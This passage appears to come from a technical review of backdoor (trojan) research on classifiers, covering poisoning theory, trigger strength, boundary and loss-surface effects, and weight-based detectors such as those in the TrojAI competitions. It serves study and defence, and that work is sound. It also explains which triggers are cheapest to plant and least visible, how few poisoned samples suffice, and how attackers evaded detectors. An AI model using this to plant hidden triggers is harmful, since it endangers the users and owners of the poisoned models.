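which assigns an input to the source class if f(x) is positive. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is a feature that responds to how far an input lies along the direction u, on either side, and c is an offset. Training minimises the average squared difference between f(x) and the label, with unlimited data. Seddik and Seddik focus on triggers that are perpendicular to the difference between the classes, once the spread of the data is taken into account.

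Two numbers describe the geometry. The signal strength S is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them, measured in units of the spread in that direction. The trigger scale T is the size of a trigger of strength 1, measured in the same kind of units. With clean data, training sets β and c to zero, and the accuracy is Φ(S), the share of a standard bell curve below S, which is 93.3% for S = 1.5.

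### Why accuracy barely moves

Poisoning changes w, β and c by amounts proportional to π. Seddik and Seddik prove that, at a given trigger strength, accuracy changes only in proportion to π². If π falls by a factor of ten, the function changes about a tenth as much and accuracy about a hundredth as much.

The reason is that a small change in f affects only the inputs close to the decision boundary. Lowering f there moves some source inputs to the wrong side and some target inputs to the right side. The two classes are equally dense at the boundary, so the gain cancels the loss. To first order, the accuracies on the two classes are

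source: Φ(S) − πK and target: Φ(S) + πK, with K = φ(S)(1 + S²)/S,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For S = 1.5, K is about 0.28. At π = 1%, accuracy on the source class falls by about 0.28 percentage points, accuracy on the target class rises by the same amount, and the average stays where it was.

Seddik and Seddik conclude that the attack leaves no detectable first-order trace. This is true of average accuracy, but accuracy on each class does shift to first order. K doesn't depend on α, so the shift comes from the extra target labels and would be the same if the attacker relabelled the examples without adding a trigger. A defender who found it would have evidence of mislabelled data, but not specifically of a trojan. The model also predicts that accuracy on the target class will rise, whereas *BadNets* reported a fall on clean speed-limit signs, so something else must explain that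 result.

The cancellation works because the clean classifier in this model is optimal. Moving its boundary slightly in any direction barely lowers its accuracy, since inputs at the boundary are equally likely to belong to either class. A real network isn't optimal, so a small change could noticeably raise or lower its accuracy.

### Fixed and learned features

Seddik and Seddik then find that the trigger strength needed for an attack to succeed at a given rate depends on whether the neuron can adapt its feature to the data.

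A quadratic feature in a fixed random direction hardly helps to learn the trigger, because in many dimensions that direction is almost perpendicular to the trigger, so only the linear part learns it. The poisoned points make up a share of the data proportional to π and sit at a distance α along the trigger direction v, so training gives that direction a weight proportional to πα. A triggered input lies at the same distance, so its score changes by an amount proportional to πα². To keep that change constant as π falls, α has to grow as π^(−1/2).

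When the feature is learned, the direction u can turn towards the trigger. The squared term is then roughly α² for triggered inputs and small for most clean ones, so it detects the trigger well. Training gives this term a curvature β proportional to πα². Its effect on a triggered input is proportional to βα², and therefore to πα⁴, so α only has to grow as π^(−1/4) to keep the effect constant as π shrinks.

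For very small poison fractions, the success rate with fixed features is

Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2)), where e = πα²T².

With S = 1.5, T = 1 and a target success rate of 90%, the second term has to be 1.5 + 1.28 = 2.78, because Φ reaches 0.9 at 1.28. The factor (1 + 2S²)/S is 3.67, so e/(e + 2) must be about 0.759 and e about 6.29. With fixed features, the required strength is therefore √(6.29/π), or 25 at π = 1% and 251 at π = 0.01%. The formula for learned features has πα⁴T⁴ in place of e and 4 in place of 2, which gives strengths of about 6 and 19. When the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong with fixed features but only about 3.2 times as strong with learned ones.

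These formulas apply in the limit as π approaches zero. Seddik and Seddik also give exact equations for any π, and the table uses them to compare attacks that succeed 90% of the time. The last column lists estimates, from the same equations, of how many clean inputs get a different answer from the trojaned neuron than from a clean one.

| Features | Poison fraction π | Strength (limit) | Strength (exact) | Clean inputs with a changed answer |
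|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 25 | 25 | 1.1% |
| Fixed | 0.01% | 251 | 251 | 0.11% |
| Learned | 1% | 6.0 | 7.7 | 0.6% |
| Learned | 0.01% | 18.8 | 19.4 | 0.09% |

With learned features and π = 1%, the trojaned neuron classifies 0.6% of clean inputs differently from the clean neuron, but its average accuracy is only about 0.05 percentage points lower. A defender with a clean neuron for comparison could look for these disagreements directly, after allowing for the usual differences between clean models.

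The table also shows that a more vulnerable learner doesn't necessarily change more of its clean answers. Learned features make the attack easier but change fewer clean answers than fixed features do, because the detector responds mainly to inputs far out along the trigger direction, whereas fixed features force the whole decision boundary to tilt. In both cases, the number of changed clean answers shrinks more slowly than the poison fraction, since an attacker with fewer poisoned examples has to use a stronger trigger.

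The two kinds of neuron also generalise differently to inputs that the training data didn't cover. Subtracting the trigger from a source input, instead of adding it, makes the fixed-feature neuron more confident that the input belongs to the source class. The learned detector squares its input, so it can't distinguish subtraction from addition. According to the exact equations, if the ordinary trigger works 90% of the time at π = 1%, the reversed trigger works about 86% of the time. This behaviour follows from the kind of feature the neuron used to learn the trigger, not from any training example.

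### Tests and idealisations

Seddik and Seddik tested the scaling laws on a synthetic mixture and on three pairs of image classes: the digits 3 and 8, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds. The trained models matched the predicted exponents of about −1/4 and −1/2. For the image pairs, however, the 10,000 training points were not real images but samples from Gaussian distributions with the same average and spread as the real images. The tests therefore confirm the equations for Gaussian data with realistic statistics, but don't show whether they hold for real images.

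At π = 1% and a strength of 1, the attack on the digit pair succeeded 97% of the time with a learned feature and 15% of the time without one. Clean accuracy was also higher with the feature, at 97% compared with 85%, so the quadratic feature had improved the classifier in general. The comparison is fairer on the synthetic data, where both models had a clean accuracy of 93%. At a strength of 5, the attack there succeeded 70% of the time with the feature and 33% without it. Seddik and Seddik report only average clean accuracy, so they didn't test the prediction that the two classes shift in opposite directions.

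They also trained a neural network in the lazy and the feature-learning regimes. A weaker trigger was enough in the feature-learning regime at every poison fraction they tried. This is evidence that the contrast extends beyond one neuron, but it doesn't establish the exponents for networks in general.

The main analysis also simplifies by assuming that the learned feature points exactly at the trigger, instead of deriving its direction from training. When Seddik and Seddik trained everything together, with S = 1.5 and π = 10%, the feature lined up closely with a weak trigger (an overlap of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and less closely with a strong one (0.64). The success rate was still within 3 percentage points of the best that any direction could achieve. Partial alignment is enough because the detector becomes the easier option for the attacker once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4), which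 is about 0.32 at π = 1% and 0.1 at π = 0.01%.

An auditor who assumes fixed features would expect an attacker with a poison fraction of 0.01% to need a trigger about 13 times as strong as the one that actually works, and might not look for weaker ones.

### When stronger triggers backfire

The quadratic neuron learns from unlimited data. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analyse linear classifiers in the more realistic case where the number of input values is comparable to the number of training examples. They also separate the trigger's strength in training from its strength at test time, which Seddik and Seddik treat as one. An attacker can make the trigger as strong as they like in the training data, but a sticker on a real stop sign has to be a reasonable size. Flynn and colleagues therefore vary the training strength α and keep the test strength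 fixed.

Flynn and colleagues find that clean accuracy rises as the training trigger gets stronger. A poisoned image with a faint trigger is, in effect, a mislabelled image, and it pulls the classifier away from the correct rule. If the trigger is strong, the classifier can use it to fit the wrong label, and the rest of the image has less influence. With a loss function such as the logistic loss, an example contributes almost nothing to training once the classifier fits its label by a wide margin. For such losses and unlimited data, they prove that the trained weights approach those from training on the clean examples alone as the trigger strength α grows, provided that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

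Accuracy therefore rises towards the level of a clean model, not above it. The result doesn't explain the cases in *BadNets* where a trojaned network made slightly fewer errors on clean digits than the untampered one.

With limited data, a further effect makes this change visible in accuracy. When the trigger's own contribution is negligible, clean accuracy is approximately

Φ(h / √(ah² + ζ)),

where h measures how strongly the weights point along the true difference between the classes, a depends on the data, and ζ is random noise in the weights caused by the limited training set. If ζ is zero, h cancels out, and a classifier with weaker weights in the right direction is just as accurate. If ζ is positive, a smaller h means that noise has more influence. For example, with a = 0.444 and ζ = 0.1, reducing h from 1 to 0.8 lowers accuracy from 91.2% to 90.2%. With ζ = 0 it would stay at 93.3%.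 Theories that assume unlimited data can therefore miss damage that poisoned examples do to clean accuracy.

The success rate behaves differently. It rises with the training strength at first, reaches a peak and then falls. For classifiers trained with squared error, the weight on the trigger direction is approximately

Aα / (B + Dα²),

where A, B and D depend on the data and the poison fraction. When α is small, a stronger trigger teaches the classifier to rely on it more. When α is large, even a tiny weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, so training has no reason to make the weight any larger. A test trigger of ordinary size then has little effect.

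The fixed-feature neuron has the same property. Its weight on the trigger direction peaks at a trigger strength α of about √(2/π), or 14 for π = 1% and T = 1. Its success rate keeps rising with α only because Seddik and Seddik strengthen the test trigger along with the training trigger.

Flynn and colleagues checked their theory on about 9,600 training photographs of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, each with 3,072 values. The trigger was a patch of 2 × 2 pixels in a corner. Logistic regression on these images closely matched the predictions. They then trained a ResNet-18 on 25 different splits of the data, and again clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger while the success rate peaked and fell. This is better evidence about real networks than the Gaussian tests of the quadratic neuron, but it covers only two classes. Because it measures only accuracy and success rate,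 it also doesn't show that the trojaned ResNet approached a clean one in other respects.

A calculation for the linear classifier suggests that learning a trigger can have very little effect on scores for clean images. Flynn and colleagues divided the variance of these scores into parts and found that 79.9% came from the true difference between the classes, 19.7% from noise due to limited data and less than 0.5% from the trigger direction. A defender who looked only at these scores would have to detect the trigger's contribution amid noise with about 40 times its variance.

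### Where a trigger is cheapest

Flynn and colleagues also prove, for squared error, that the most effective trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. The training data include few clean examples that would count against a large weight in that direction. They tried 20 directions on the ResNet-18, and attacks worked best along those with low variance.

Seddik and Seddik's formulas imply that the required strength is lower for triggers in directions where the data vary little, although they appear to claim the opposite in their text. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, where T is the trigger's size divided by the spread of the data in its direction. For a trigger of a given size, the required strength is therefore lowest where the spread is smallest. Their image tests used the direction of greatest variance, which by these formulas requires the most strength.

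The unused pixel is the extreme case. As the variance of clean inputs in a direction falls to zero, the strength the attacker needs also falls towards zero in the formulas. The triggers that are easiest to plant are therefore the ones clean inputs are least likely to reveal. This counts against the idea that an effective trojan must greatly change ordinary behaviour, at least for classifiers this simple.

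### The number of poisoned examples

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that planting a trojan took nearly the same number of malicious documents for language models of very different sizes. Larger models are trained on more text, so the fraction of poisoned documents needed fell as the training set grew.

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a theoretical counterpart of this finding, but the result explains only part of it. If the training set grows a hundredfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, π falls by a factor of 100. The quadratic neuron then needs a trigger about three times as strong, whereas the language models needed no stronger trigger. It is also unclear what α would mean for a trigger made of words.

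The theorem of Manoj and Blum comes closer. For data that leave some features unused, they prove that an attack works when the number of poisoned examples is at least a constant times

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε,

where V is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, δ is the probability that the attack fails and ε is the share of triggered inputs that may escape. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula, so adding clean data doesn't dilute the poison. The difference from the quadratic neuron lies in how the learner treats rare examples. Manoj and Blum's learner has to fit every training example, however rare, while the neuron minimises an average and can sacrifice a small group.

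Even this theorem doesn't fully match the results for language models. V usually grows with model size, so the sufficient number of poisoned examples would grow too, but Souly and colleagues found that a nearly constant number was enough. The formula gives a number that is always enough, though, and real models may need far fewer.

If a constant number of poisoned examples is enough to implant a trojan, larger training sets make the trojan harder to notice in clean behaviour. In the quadratic neuron, reducing the poison fraction from 1% to 0.01% cut the share of changed clean answers from 0.6% to 0.09%, even though the trigger had to be stronger to keep the success rate at 90%. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the trigger doesn't have to get stronger, in which case the share would probably fall further.

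## Whether trojans change the decision boundary and the loss surface

In classifiers simple enough to solve exactly, a trojan can leave the answers to clean inputs almost unchanged. For deep networks, researchers instead train many copies with and without trojans and compare them. Some of these comparisons seem to conflict because they measure different kinds of smoothness. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, concluded that trojans make a network smoother when its inputs vary, while Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, concluded that trojans make it less smooth when its weights vary.

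### Margin and two kinds of smoothness

A network's margin is the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the network's answer changes. For a linear classifier M(x) = w·x + b, the distance is exactly |M(x)|/‖w‖. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers estimate the distance with an algorithm called DeepFool. It replaces the network near an image with a linear approximation, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the network's answer changes. The length of the total move is the estimate.

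Smoothness in the inputs describes how little the network's answer changes when an input changes slightly and the weights stay fixed, whereas smoothness of the loss describes how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly and the data stay fixed. At a minimum of the loss, a small change d in the weights raises the loss by about ½ dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The largest eigenvalue of H, λ_max, is the curvature in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and the minimum is called sharp when λ_max is large.

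A network can be smooth in its inputs and still have a sharp minimum. For example, the function f(x) = abx, with weights a and b, has loss ½(ab − 1)² when trained on one data point with x = 1 and label 1. The weights a = b = 1 fit this point perfectly, and so do a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both choices give the same function, so they are equally smooth in the input. But λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, is a² + b² at these solutions, which is 2 for the first choice and about 100 for the second.

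### Margins in 3,460 networks

Edraki, Karim and colleagues trained 3,460 networks for *Odyssey* (2020), the largest study of margins. The networks were trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and about half were clean. The trojaned networks had 47 different trigger patterns, usually at random positions, and poison fractions of 15% to 20%. Their trojans were many-to-one (every class is sent to a single target), many-to-many (each class is sent to a different target), or mixed, which combines these and leaves some triggered images with their correct labels.

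The table shows average margins, including those of networks from an early TrojAI round that had only many-to-one trojans. The percentages compare each average with the clean average.

| Dataset | Clean | Many-to-one | Many-to-many | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, round 0 | 5.73 | 3.44 (−40%) | – | – |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.846 (−20%) | 0.896 (−16%) | 0.883 (−17%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 (−3%) | 0.974 (+6%) | 0.973 (+6%) |
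| Fashion-MNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 (−10%) | 0.285 (+6%) | 0.270 (0%) |

Many-to-one trojans lowered the average margin in every dataset, but many-to-many trojans raised it on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Trojans therefore don't always pull the decision boundary closer to clean images, though all four rows are consistent with many-to-one trojans doing so. Edraki and colleagues give no measure of spread, so it is unclear whether a difference of 3% is larger than the usual difference between groups of clean networks. An average can also hide opposite shifts. In Seddik and Seddik's quadratic neuron, for example, the boundary moves towards the source class and away from the target class.

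Edraki and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the triggered images in many-to-many attacks act as a regulariser, making the boundary less curved and increasing the margin. They also mention adding background noise to images as a regulariser for the trojaned networks. If the clean networks were trained without that noise, it could explain part of the larger margin, because training on noisy images tends to push the boundary away from the training images.

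According to the extra-constraint argument, the boundary has to move to accommodate triggered images. If a network gives different answers to an image and its triggered copy, the boundary must pass between them, so the image can't be further from the boundary than it is from the copy. But this limit is loose. A trigger covering 1% of a CIFAR-10 image changes about 10 pixels, or 31 colour values. If each value changes by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between the image and its copy is √(31 × 0.25), or about 2.8. The average margin of the clean CIFAR-10 networks was 0.918. If that figure uses the same scale, a typical clean image is already much closer to the boundary than the trigger requires.

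### A shared direction across the boundary

Edraki and colleagues also studied the boundary's shape by recording the direction of the shortest path to it from each of several thousand clean images. They then computed the singular values of these directions, which measure how much the set lies along each of a series of perpendicular axes. If all the paths were parallel, only one singular value would be above zero.

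After the first few, the singular values fell faster in trojaned networks than in clean ones, for both many-to-one and many-to-many trojans. Edraki and colleagues conclude that a trojan creates a dominant direction along which many different images cross the boundary. However, the first 100 axes accounted for 2% less of the total than in clean networks when the trojan was many-to-one, and 3% more when it was many-to-many. The researchers take this to mean that the boundary became slightly more curved with many-to-one trojans and slightly less curved with many-to-many trojans.

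Their detector looks for the dominant direction by using 40 clean images per class to compute a single change that pushes images across the boundary. It then adds this change to the remaining images and flags the network as trojaned if it misclassifies at least half of them. The detector correctly classified 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 networks, 86.4% of the MNIST networks and 85.3% of the Fashion-MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, it correctly classified 99.4% of the networks with many-to-many trojans, even though these networks had larger margins on average than clean ones. The dominant direction is therefore better evidence of a general effect than the margin.

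The detector did much worse on adversarially trained TrojAI networks, with 61.1% accuracy. Edraki and colleagues attribute this partly to having only five images per class and partly to the way adversarial training reshapes the decision boundary. The patch searches in TrojAI's final report found no general weakness in trojaned networks, but those searches used small patches, whereas this detector changes the whole image.

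### Smoothness around triggered inputs

Grosse and colleagues measured smoothness in the inputs. They made 250 copies of an image, added different random noise to each, and recorded the share p_k of copies that the network assigned to each class k. Their measure is the entropy of these shares,

W = −Σ p_k log p_k.

W is 0 if the network gives every copy the same answer, log 2 (about 0.69) if the copies split evenly between two classes, and 2.30 if they split evenly between ten. A low W therefore means the function is smooth around the image.

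Grosse and colleagues found that in a Fashion-MNIST network whose trigger worked 99% of the time, W was much lower for triggered images than for clean ones, especially with small amounts of noise. Earlier hypotheses had suggested that W would be high around triggered images, because a triggered 9 is close to ordinary 9s but has a different label, so the boundary should be nearby. A pattern that the network had never seen in training did not lower W in this way. W also tended to be lower when the trigger succeeded more often, with correlations of −0.77 across 17 CIFAR-10 cases and −0.58 across 79 Fashion-MNIST cases.

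This is close to what it means for a trigger to work, since a trigger that forces the answer 0 on images of every class will usually force it on slightly noisy images too. Grosse and colleagues compared triggered images with clean ones, so their results don't show whether a trojan changes the function around clean images.

They also tested patterns that nobody had planted by running Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion tool, for every class on both clean and trojaned networks. Every pattern it produced had the same smoothing effect as a planted trigger, and in their checks the patterns sent 100% of the training images to the chosen class. Results were inconclusive for universal perturbations, which cause many errors without forcing images into one class. These perturbations changed W in the opposite direction on CIFAR-10 and had no clear effect on Fashion-MNIST. The smoothing therefore seems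 to come from any pattern that forces images into one class, whether or not an attacker planted it.

This doesn't conflict with STRIP's failure on the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found, because the images STRIP overlays contain features that compete with a trigger and random noise doesn't.

### The loss surface

Karim and colleagues held the data fixed and used λ_max to track the curvature of the loss as networks trained on CIFAR-10. They found that trojaned networks ended in sharper minima than a clean one. The gap was clearest late in training, after about 100 epochs, when the networks had learned both the clean images and the trigger. For eight kinds of attack, the final λ_max was between 514 and 718.

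Karim and colleagues computed these figures from the loss on all the training images, including triggered ones, and unusually used the true labels for all of them. A trojaned network classifies a triggered 9 as a 0 with high confidence, so its loss on that image is very high when the label is 9. A small change to the weights that weakens the trojan can change the loss a lot. The measurement therefore includes the trojan's behaviour, and a defender without the triggered images couldn't repeat it. Computing the loss on clean images alone would better show whether the rest of the network had changed.

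Their theoretical argument has the same limitation. They state a theorem that the gradient of the loss can change faster in a trojaned network than in a clean one. The key step in the proof is an informal argument that the trojan depends on a small group of weights, so slightly changing those weights switches it off and sharply changes the loss on triggered images. This argument makes the theorem plausible for triggered images but doesn't extend it to clean ones.

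Karim and colleagues blame the false labels for the sharpness. They argue that if the triggered images kept their true labels, the network would treat the trigger as ordinary variation and end up clean and robust. They did not test this argument with an experiment, and their own measurements give some reason to doubt it. Two of the eight attacks, CLB and SIG, poison only images that already belong to the target class, so all the labels are true. Networks trained with these two attacks had λ_max values of 718 and 514, compared with 563 to 716 for the six attacks with false labels.

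False labels therefore can't be the whole explanation. Computing the loss with true labels can't be either, since the poisoned images in CLB and SIG also had their true labels in training. But the comparison isn't exact, because CLB and SIG needed a poison rate of 80% (presumably of the target class), while the other attacks used 10%.

The study's main purpose was to remove trojans by moving networks to flatter minima. Retraining a *BadNets* network on a small set of clean images with a sharpness penalty reduced its λ_max from 574 to 2.8 and its attack success rate from 100% to 1.9%. The same retraining without the penalty still reduced the success rate to 5.5%, so most of the reduction didn't depend on the penalty. Karim and colleagues also let the attacker apply a sharpness penalty while planting the trojan. At the strongest setting, the attack still worked 76% of the time, and clean accuracy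 was 91.7% instead of 93.0%. A trojan can therefore still work in a flatter network, though less reliably.

### Images from outside the training data

Clean test images resemble the training data, so testing on them may miss a trojan's side effects. In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) used images that belong to none of the network's classes, such as a fish for a network trained on CIFAR-10. If they had some clean training images, they warped and rotated them and pasted parts of them elsewhere to make unfamiliar images. Otherwise they distorted images from an unrelated collection.

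A network usually has low confidence in its answer for such images. The detector searches for a small change to each image that raises this confidence as much as possible, and records the average increase. The permitted change is just large enough to raise a clean reference network's average confidence to 50%. If the suspect network's confidence rises much more than the reference network's, the detector flags the suspect as trojaned.

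Mirzaei and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. In their account, a network that overfits to the trigger can still be accurate on clean images, but its decision boundary becomes distorted elsewhere. This creates "blind spots", regions where the network confidently assigns a class to images that don't belong to any. In support, they found that adding the real triggers to unfamiliar images, including random noise, made trojaned networks much more confident than clean ones.

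That experiment shows that a trigger can work on images very unlike the training data, a form of generalisation the attacker never specified. It doesn't show that the boundary is distorted in places unrelated to the trigger. Mirzaei and colleagues say that the detector's search would ideally reconstruct the trigger. If it does, the method is a form of trigger inversion that starts from images unlike the training data, and it could succeed even if the trojan added only a narrow rule.

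They tested the detector on five image datasets and eight attacks, with 160 clean and 160 trojaned networks for each dataset and type of target. With some clean images available, it was right 90.7% of the time for trojans with one target and 87.5% for trojans that give each class its own target. Without clean images, its accuracy fell to 79.4% and 79.2%. The detector therefore works on the kind of trojan that increased the margin in two of the datasets in *Odyssey*. Both results can hold because a boundary can move away from clean images and still be easy to cross from unfamiliar ones.

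The detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 78.7% to 96.8%, depending on which collection supplied the unfamiliar images. Across six TrojAI rounds, it ranged from 61.3% to 86.2%. Neural Cleanse, one of the detectors used for comparison, was right only 23.1% of the time on trojans with many targets. This is puzzling because half the networks were clean, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Reversing all its answers would have given 76.9%, so its signal may have been informative but poorly calibrated.

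Mirzaei and colleagues also give a theorem for linear classifiers and for two-layer networks in the lazy regime, both trained with squared error. Under the theorem, sensitivity to small input changes grows at least in proportion to (m/n)‖t‖, where m/n is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples and ‖t‖ is the size of the trigger. In the linear case, this bound can't hold for large triggers. Weights of zero give a training error that doesn't depend on the trigger, and the best weights must do at least as well, which limits their size.

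A calculation shows that sensitivity can even fall. Suppose that inputs have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the clean weights have length 1 and are perpendicular to the trigger. If m/n is 0.1 and the attacker's label is 1, the weight on the trigger direction is

0.1‖t‖ / (1.1 + 0.1‖t‖²),

which is never more than about 0.15. The other weights shrink to 1/1.1, or 0.91, of their clean length, because the poisoned examples all have the same label whatever the rest of the input looks like. The total length is then at most 0.92, so the trojaned classifier is less sensitive than the clean one. With an attacker's label of 3 it could be slightly more sensitive. The theorem therefore can't explain why the detector works.

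### A control for the trojan itself

In a typical poisoned training set, some images have a trigger and some have false labels. Either alone could change a network without inserting a trojan. To separate their effects, researchers would need to train four groups of networks on the same images with the same settings: one with triggers, one with false labels, one with both and one with neither.

| Group | Trigger on some images | Labels of those images |
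|---|---|---|
| A: clean | No | True |
| B: trigger only | Yes | True |
| C: label noise only | No | The same number of random false labels |
| D: trojaned | Yes | The attacker's |

For any measurement, such as the margin, the effect specific to the trojan is (D − C) − (B − A). Suppose the average margins were 0.92 in group A, 0.94 in B, 0.95 in C and 0.97 in D. The trojaned networks would have larger margins than the clean ones, but the effect specific to the trojan would be zero. Each group also needs several networks with different random initial weights, to show how much results ordinarily vary between training runs.

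Random label noise might distort the decision boundary more than a trojan does, because a network has to memorise random false labels one by one, whereas a single rule covers all the triggered images. It would be useful to add a fifth group in which the same images get the attacker's labels but not the trigger. This group would also have the same class sizes as the trojaned group. In the neural-collapse experiments, class sizes differed between the clean and trojaned networks.

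The main comparisons in the four studies cover only parts of this design.

| Study | Trigger with true labels | Label noise alone | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edraki and colleagues | No separate group | No | Many networks, but no spread given for margins |
| Grosse and colleagues | No, but tested patterns absent from training | No | Yes |
| Karim and colleagues | Two attacks with true labels, which still plant a trojan | No | One sharpness value per attack |
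| Mirzaei and colleagues | No separate group | No | Yes, 20 trojaned networks per attack |

Label noise may be the most important omission, because the false labels alone account for the first-order shift in each class's accuracy in Seddik and Seddik's neuron. If deep networks behave similarly, mislabelled data may cause some of the reported changes to boundaries and loss surfaces. Testing this on CIFAR-10 with five groups of 20 would take 100 networks, far fewer than Edraki and colleagues trained.

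## What weight-based detectors pick up, and how model size affects them

A defender who has many networks and knows which are trojaned can train a classifier on their weights to look for any difference between the two groups, without a theory of what a trojan changes. Such classifiers were almost perfect in some competitions and no better than guessing in others. A high score means that the trojaned and clean networks differ, but the difference could come from a narrow rule, a change to the whole network, or something else about how researchers made the trojaned networks.

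### The TrojAI competitions

Much of the evidence comes from competitions the TrojAI programme held from 2020. In each round, research teams built detectors using networks labelled as clean or trojaned. A server at the National Institute of Standards and Technology then ran the detectors on networks the teams hadn't seen. The rounds covered image classification, object detection, text, malware detection and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and error.

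Besides AUC, the organisers scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% scores about 0.69, and confident mistakes can push the score much higher. According to Reese and colleagues, the target in early rounds was 0.345, half the score for guessing.

### Information in the size of the weights

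In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that average weight size did not distinguish trojaned from clean ResNet image classifiers in TrojAI's round 11. One might expect larger weights in a trojaned network because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. For each network, they computed the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of every tensor, or block of weights, and averaged the norms. The averages for clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that using them to sort the networks gave an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

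They then gave the separate norms of all the tensors to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its accuracy was 0.64 on networks it hadn't seen. The norms therefore contain some information about the trojan, but Huster and colleagues had no strong explanation for this. Trojans might make the weights larger in some layers and smaller in others, which an average can hide. The result also fits Cinà and colleagues' finding that, among simpler classifiers, only the less flexible ones needed larger weights to learn a trigger.

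### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues then asked whether a flat boundary could separate clean from trojaned networks if each weight counted as one coordinate. Their method compares networks with the same architecture and has six steps:

1. Flatten the network's weights into one long list, leaving out any tensors whose size varies between networks.
2. Subtract the weights of a reference model, if the networks have a common starting point.
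3. Divide the values in each tensor by their standard deviation.
4. Choose the 25 most informative tensors, and then the 1,000 most informative values in them.
5. If the networks started from random weights, sort the values in each tensor by size before choosing the 1,000.
6. Fit a logistic regression to the chosen values.

The reference model matters because most TrojAI networks for images and text are fine-tuned copies of a few public models. Subtracting its weights shifts every network by the same amount, so this step alone can't make clean and trojaned networks easier to separate with a flat boundary. It helps when combined with normalisation. Suppose a weight of 0.500 in the reference model becomes 0.502 in one network and 0.506 in another. Both are nearly identical to the original, but if a typical change in that tensor is 0.002, the normalised changes are 1 and 3. In round 10, which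 tested object detectors, the AUC was 0.96 with the reference model and 0.90 without it.

The method chooses individual values by measuring how well each one alone separates the training networks, then keeping those whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction. Choosing tensors first prevents the largest ones from dominating. A language model might have 20 million weights in the table that represents its vocabulary and only 64 in a normalisation layer, but the 64 could be more informative.

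Sorting deals with the arbitrary order of neurons. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of 64 neurons can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ ways, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them, so the tenth weight in one network doesn't correspond to the tenth weight in another. After sorting, the first value in a tensor is always its smallest weight and the last is always its largest, so values at the same position can be compared across networks. But sorting discards the information about which weight had which value.

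The last step gives the probability that a network is trojaned as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · T + b))),

where T is the list of chosen values and training sets the coefficients w and the offset b. Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50 training networks to work well.

### Results by round

A team at the International Computer Science Institute took a similar approach, training a classifier on summary statistics of the weights. These included the largest weight, the mean, the norms and the singular values, computed for each layer or each channel within a layer. The table compares the two methods' AUCs with the best results that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

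| TrojAI round | Linear weight classification | Weight statistics | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11: image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.86 |
| 12: malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13: object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14: reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |
| 16: reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
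| 17: malware detection | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18: malware detection | – | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Linear weight classification had an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00 in five of its six rounds, with the same settings throughout. Its probabilities were less reliable than its rankings. In round 16 its cross-entropy was 0.69, so by that measure it did no better than answering 50% every time. In round 13 its cross-entropy was 1.14, which means it was often confident and wrong.

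These results show that ordinary trojans can leave traces in the weights. They don't contradict the theorems on undetectable trojans, which concern attackers who use cryptography to hide the change.

### Trojans designed to be hard to find

The networks in most TrojAI rounds came from attackers who weren't trying to defeat weight analysis. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition with harder targets. The organisers fine-tuned clean networks to respond to a trigger, with penalties that kept them similar to clean networks. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that resembled the trigger but didn't match it exactly. The main detection track had 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, trained on handwritten digits, two sets of small photographs and German traffic signs.

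Three published detectors did poorly, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.74, while the winning entry had an AUC of 0.9998. For three of the four datasets, the winning team computed simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and trained simple regression models on them.

In the competition's attack track, entrants built trojaned digit classifiers whose triggers worked at least 97% of the time and tried to evade a set of detectors. The organisers then used one of the best methods to make 1,000 new networks, half of them trojaned, for a final detection round. The published detectors had AUCs of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.49 on these networks, but two teams scored a perfect 1.00. One of those teams had trained a classifier directly on the weights.

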